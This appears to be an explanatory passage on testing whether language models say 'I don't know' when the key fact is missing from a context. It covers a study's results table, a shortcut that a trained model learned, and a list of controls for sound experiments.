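A corrupted file still contains an answer, so the test can't show what a model does when the file contains none. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 39 models and 3,344 pairs of contexts. In one version of each pair, they replaced, removed or blurred the information needed for the answer and left most of the other text alone. A model passed only if it answered correctly from the complete version and replied "I don't know" to the incomplete one.

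| Model | Correct with the fact | Declined without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, extended reasoning | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, extended reasoning | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 51.3% | 33.4% |

Qwen3.6 27B with extended reasoning looks like the best of these models when the test always includes the fact, but it passed only about a third of the pairs. The result for Llama 3.1 8B also differs sharply from Fasolino's, where a compressed version of the same model declined every time the passages were off-topic. The prompts were different, but the most likely reason is that a passage on the right subject with one fact missing looks much more like a usable source than an off-topic passage does.

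The complete and incomplete versions of a file need to share a question. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on complete contexts from one type of question and incomplete contexts from another, the model learned to respond to the type of question. It then declined 62 per cent of answerable questions of one type and answered 63 per cent of unanswerable questions of the other. If a test used different questions for complete and incomplete files, this habit could look like careful reading.

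In Aldermere, the researcher could remove the river level and every other trace of the flood, then ask whether the river overflowed last spring. The model should answer that the file doesn't include this information. This check complements the main test but can't replace it, because a model that recognises when a fact is missing may still ignore a central fact that is present, or let a peripheral one, such as the colour of the town hall, affect its answer.

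### Controls for a sound experiment

An experiment with central and peripheral facts needs at least these controls:

- a written prediction of how each edit should change the right response, made before the model runs
- a second reader, human or model, who confirms that each edited file supports the new fact and no longer implies the old one
- a run without the file, to find out what the model already knows
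- saved copies of every prompt, to confirm that each edit took place and that the baseline is unedited
- repeated runs of the unchanged file, and a paraphrase that keeps its facts
- central and peripheral edits of similar size and type, tested in more than one position
- a version without any sentence that states the conclusion
- a new conversation for every run, with the same instructions and order of text
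- a version with the central fact missing
- a reading of sampled outputs, to see whether the model accepted, questioned or rejected the new fact.
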